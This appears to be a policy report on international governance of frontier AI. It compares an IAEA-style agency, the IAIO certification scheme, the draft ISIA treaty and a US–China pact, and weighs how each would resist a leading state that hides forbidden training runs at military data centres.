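The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the appeal for global oversight of frontier AI models. The appeal sets no thresholds and creates no agency (Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026)). It also does not ask for slower development, which its signatories reject, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Grupo de países quer criar um órgão de supervisão global da IA* (2026). On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree by next year on a framework with independent oversight (The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026)).

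These leaders have not proposed voting rules or a scale of dues, so the table uses the IAEA's. The five recognised nuclear powers need not accept IAEA inspections, so an AI agency on the same terms would inspect every country except those leading in AI.

The nuclear powers also shared an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from other states. Trager and colleagues see less shared interest in AI, where a government might hope to use inspections to learn what its rivals' best companies can do. They also consider referral to the Security Council too political and too slow for a fast-moving technology.

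### Certifying countries

A country would earn the IAIO's certificate by regulating its own AI industry. In one version, its regulator would license training runs above a limit such as 10²⁴ calculations, the companies that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. IAIO staff would check the country's laws and its ability to enforce them. Other countries could refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, or to sell those countries chips.

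Civil aviation already works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits each country's safety oversight and publishes the results. It cannot ground an airline, but the United States can ban the airlines of a country that falls short.

Trager and colleagues suggest making these trade restrictions a condition of certification. A country that kept buying from an uncertified country would then risk losing its own certificate. As under reverse consensus, governments would have to cooperate to prevent punishment for a breach, rather than to impose it. But if a large market left the arrangement, others might follow, and the system could break down.

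National regulators would inspect the leading companies because foreign inspectors might steal the companies' methods. The leading powers would therefore in effect inspect themselves. A government that wanted weak oversight could appoint a lenient regulator, and the IAIO would depend heavily on that government for information about the regulator's work.

### The draft treaty

ISIA would have much stronger powers. The draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. It also gives governments 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared sites, where ISIA would monitor them continuously. If inspectors can't tell whether chips are doing forbidden work, the owner must switch them off. A state would therefore gain much less by obstructing inspectors, because it would lose the use of the chips they couldn't check.

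Its drafters offer the text as an illustration and admit that they are not well versed in international law. The voting rules have some weak points:

- A challenge inspection needs 8 of the Executive Council's 15 votes. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless 31 of 41 council members vote to stop it.
- The inspected state must approve the members of a challenge inspection team.
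- The Council needs ten members present, so six could paralyse it by staying away. Its five permanent seats belong to the permanent members of the Security Council, which would need only one ally.
- Appointing a director-general takes a two-thirds majority, so six votes could keep the post empty.

Members could weaken ISIA's review of training runs by cutting its budget for staff. A developer must report a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations in advance, but may start if ISIA has not answered within 30 days. ISIA can extend the deadline, but with fewer staff it would have to choose between delaying harmless projects and letting some start without review.

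### A pact between two powers

Under the START treaties, American and Russian diplomats, officers and technical experts met in a joint commission that worked in private and decided by consensus. Each country had its own inspectors, who under the first treaty watched certain sites around the clock and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a banned item (Wasil and colleagues). Under a similar agreement on AI, China could post inspectors at American data centres and the United States could post them at Chinese ones.

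The two governments are still far from such a pact. Their new dialogue is meant to cover how each side tests advanced models before release, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi, who met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks includes the agreement (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). The Chinese news agency Xinhua quoted Xi in more general terms, as saying that the two countries should keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

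Without a written text, the two sides could later disagree about what they had promised. The promise would also be hard to verify, because a satellite can't show whether an officer considered a machine's advice or simply approved it.

### How each design resists weakening

The ratings below are this report's own. "Good" means the design would largely withstand the method, "fair" means it would partly withstand it, and "poor" means a determined state could probably succeed with it.

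| Method | IAEA-style agency | IAIO | ISIA | US–China pact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow mandate | Poor: a faithful copy would not cover the leaders | Poor: covers civilian AI only | Good: covers military chips too, if negotiators keep that rule | Poor: both sides may want the same exemptions |
| Blocked decisions | Fair: the Board can vote, but heavy penalties face a veto | Unclear: no voting rule yet | Fair: no veto, but six absentees can stop the Council | Poor: either side can block a joint finding |
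| Restricted access | Fair: international inspectors, but states can reject individuals | Poor: leaders inspect their own companies | Fair: entry within 24 hours, but states approve the team | Fair: a side that shuts out inspectors can expect the same |
| Money and staff | Poor: two states could owe over 40 per cent of the dues | Fair: a small staff, but states can starve their own regulators | Poor: similar dues, and unanswered requests can become approvals | Good: each side pays the inspectors it relies on |
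| Lapse | Good: no expiry date | Fair: no expiry date, but a large market's exit could end it | Fair: unlimited duration, but the top post can stay empty | Poor: either side can suspend it |
| Other forums | Poor: a leader could join a weaker body and lose little | Fair: uncertified states could still trade with one another | Fair: outsiders lose access to chips, unless a chipmaking power is among them | Good: no other body could replace the rival's inspectors |

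Adding up these ratings would be a mistake, because one failure can cancel several strengths. ISIA rates well partly because its drafters did not have to bargain with anyone. The United States, China and Russia would almost certainly ask for a veto or a military exemption before joining, and either would make ISIA more like the IAEA.

### One case, four outcomes

Suppose a country called Northland leads in AI and has a permanent seat on the Security Council. It owns 2 million advanced chips and keeps 200,000 of them in military data centres, which it exempts from inspection when it joins an international AI body. A year later, satellite images and a whistleblower suggest that a Northland company trained a forbidden model at one of these sites. Northland denies it and objects to any finding against it.

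The exemption helps Northland more than the objection does. The forbidden run in the earlier example needed 5 million chip-hours, which 200,000 chips could supply in 25 hours. A state that wants to cheat will also choose the site where it is least likely to be caught. With the payoffs used earlier (a gain of 3 from cheating, a loss of 6 if caught), a 60 per cent chance of detection deters a leader. If foreign spies have only a 30 per cent chance of noticing a run at an exempt site, a leader can expect to gain from cheating there (3 − 1.8 = 1.2), however good the inspections are elsewhere.

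**The IAEA-style agency.** Suppose its founders do require the leaders to accept inspections, but copy the IAEA's exemption. Northland would then have to report the total number of chips it moves to military use, but inspectors couldn't ask what those chips do. The Board could still look for missing civilian chips and declare itself "not able to verify" Northland's compliance. That finding could well pass, since it would need 18 votes if all 35 members voted, and Northland would have only one. Northland would then veto any penalty in the Security Council, and losing technical aid would barely affect an AI leader.

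Northland would say that the training run was military and therefore outside the IAIO's remit. The IAIO could reply that a regulator which lets companies move their work to military sites does not deserve a certificate. But its evidence would come largely from Northland, and without a voting rule it is unclear whether Northland could block the decision. If Northland did lose its certificate, other countries would impose trade penalties under their own laws, which neither Northland nor the Security Council could veto.

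**ISIA.** The draft treaty has no military exemption, so to exempt its military, Northland would have to join with a reservation, a declaration that it does not accept part of a treaty. The draft does not mention reservations, so general treaty law would apply, which allows them unless they defeat the treaty's purpose. Other members would have good grounds to argue that this one does, but they might accept it anyway to keep Northland in the treaty.

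If they refused the reservation and Northland joined on the normal terms, eight votes would be enough to order an inspection, and Northland would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. It could still delay the inspection by rejecting inspectors. A majority could also find Northland in violation and order it to give up chips.

If Northland ignored the order, the treaty would allow "Protective Actions", which include sabotage and military strikes. A member with credible evidence could take them without the Council's approval, and the Council would review them afterwards. But Northland, like every permanent member of the Security Council, has nuclear weapons, so few governments would dare to bomb its data centres. Cautious members might even vote against a finding because it would help another state justify an attack.

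**The pact with a rival.** The rival would probably have demanded the same exemption, leaving both countries' military sites closed. Northland could block a joint finding, but its rival could reach its own conclusion and respond the same day. In January 2023 the US State Department formally accused Russia of violating New START, even though the treaty's joint commission had not met since October 2021. Russia still did not comply. Northland's rival would also have trouble forcing compliance, since its main penalty would be to abandon its own restraint and restart the race it had wanted to stop.

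### Can trade penalties hurt an AI leader?

The IAIO depends most on whether enough countries enforce the ban. Suppose Northland's AI companies make a profit of 100 abroad and breaking the rules is worth 60 to Northland. If the countries that enforce the ban account for 40 per cent of that profit, Northland loses 40 by breaking the rules and still has a net gain of 20. The ban deters Northland only if those countries account for more than 60 per cent of the profit.

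The ban would also harm those countries, though their businesses could switch fairly easily if a certified company elsewhere sold a similar model. If Northland's models were much better, or its main competitor had also lost its certificate, governments would be tempted to find reasons not to enforce the ban. Trade penalties therefore work best when one leading country breaks the rules and another keeps them. They would work badly if the United States and China both hid training runs in military data centres.

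A ban would also be hard to enforce. Customs officers can stop a crate of chips, but they cannot easily tell whether engineers used an uncertified model to design a car or write its software. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods.

Refusing to sell chips might hurt more. American chip designers rely on Taiwanese factories and Dutch chipmaking machines, so those two governments could in theory enforce rules against the United States. But Taiwan depends on American military support. The Dutch government published the September appeal, but cutting off an ally would be a much bigger step.

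China is more exposed, but much of this penalty is already in force. In November 2026 Washington again tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including chips Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said China was buying few of the H200 chips it could still get under licence while it tried to build its own supply, and that it was probably many years behind. He was defending American policy, so his estimate calls for some caution. Still, it suggests that refusing a country chips can slow it down while giving it a reason to make its own.

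Threatening to withhold chips has little effect on a country that already can't buy them, though offering to restore access could have much more. But Trager and colleagues expect that a certificate would be required for chip exports but wouldn't guarantee them. If China could comply fully and still not get the chips, it would have little reason to open its data centres.

Trade law would probably not prevent such penalties. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules let a state act to protect life or its essential security interests. A panel might ask how important the goal was, how much the ban contributed to it, how far it restricted trade, and whether a milder measure would do. A ban based on agreed international standards would have a reasonable chance of passing. If Northland won anyway, the countries that imposed the ban could usually keep it in place by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body,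 which has no members to hear the case.

### What founders must settle first

The founders of an AI body should settle at the start who can block a decision, whether inspectors may enter military sites, how the body is funded, and how members can change the rules. A state that benefits from a weak rule is unlikely to give it up later. In 1999 the IAEA's members approved a larger Board, but 25 years later too few had ratified the change for it to take effect. The IAEA gained wider inspection rights only through the voluntary Additional Protocol.

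If leading powers refuse to open their military sites, founders should at least cap the number of chips those sites may hold and let someone check that the sites stay under the cap.

The founders can leave technical details for later if they allow members to decide them by vote. Under the draft treaty, the director-general can change the limit on training runs immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, and if members can't reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority decides. The Council can also raise the annual limit of 20 challenge inspections per country by majority vote. But every member must accept any change to the voting rules, so a mistake in those rules would be very hard to correct.

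In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), the legal scholar Jianyun Huang proposes starting with a general treaty on civilian AI and adding protocols with stronger duties as governments become willing to accept them. The ozone treaties developed this way. Huang favors this approach because countries at different stages of development often deadlock in the IAEA. But Northland could join the general treaty, take credit for joining and never sign the protocol on inspections. Huang's approach would be safer if the first treaty gave inspectors a right to enter declared sites and left only the inspection methods to later protocols.

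Trager and colleagues would let countries choose whether to adopt trade penalties at first, then require them to do so after some years. The voluntary period would help attract members, but the founding text should set the date when it ends. Otherwise a country with much to lose could join early and vote against making the penalties compulsory.

Guterres's deadline is short, but 52 governments negotiated the civil aviation treaty even faster, in about a month in late 1944. They all wanted planes to cross borders safely, whereas AI's leading powers have not yet agreed that they want inspectors.

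### Can any agency work?

Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an AI version of the IAEA was unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control. Rost's argument that testers cannot prove a model harmless gives another reason for doubt. Other sceptics accept the need for rules but not for a new organisation. *International AI Institutions* describes a trend towards extending existing institutions and signing non-binding agreements instead of treaties. President Trump rejects global regulation altogether.

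Supporters of these bodies point out that AI crosses borders. Huang notes that a model trained in Silicon Valley can be in use in Nairobi within seconds, and that developers can move to countries with weak rules. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, believes the United States and China will see some kind of safety barrier as in their own interest. A candidate to succeed Guterres as UN chief has called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

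These arguments partly address different questions. Supporters show that governments need something no single country can provide, but not that an agency could provide it. Kozyulin's objection is strongest against an agency that tries to control finished models, since anyone can copy a file. It is weaker against one that monitors the large clusters of chips used to train the most advanced models, because those are expensive and hard to hide.

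That answer holds only while dangerous models need large clusters. If researchers learn to train them on a few ordinary machines, counting chips will no longer help. The draft treaty therefore bans some research into more efficient training. Under its *Article IX*, ISIA could interview researchers, place auditors in high-risk organisations and keep track of where certain scientists work. The head of an Amazon research lab said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a leading model, which is one reason to think such monitoring is feasible. But tracking scientists' whereabouts would seriously intrude on people who may have done nothing wrong, and governments would have a much better reason to resist it than to resist chip counts.

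An agency can survive a hostile member, but the sceptics also argue convincingly that it can't do much if every leading power is hostile. Trager and colleagues note that the permanent members of the Security Council share an interest in preventing catastrophes and in keeping dangerous technology from smaller groups. That might be enough to support an agency that mostly inspects other countries, as the IAEA does. But those countries would resent the inequality, and the agency would do nothing about a race between the leading powers.

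Governments could partly test how a proposed AI body would hold up without creating one. The United States and China could each let the other count the chips at one civilian data centre. The count would need no new technology and would reveal almost nothing about the AI models there. If either government refused even this, better treaty language would probably not change its mind.
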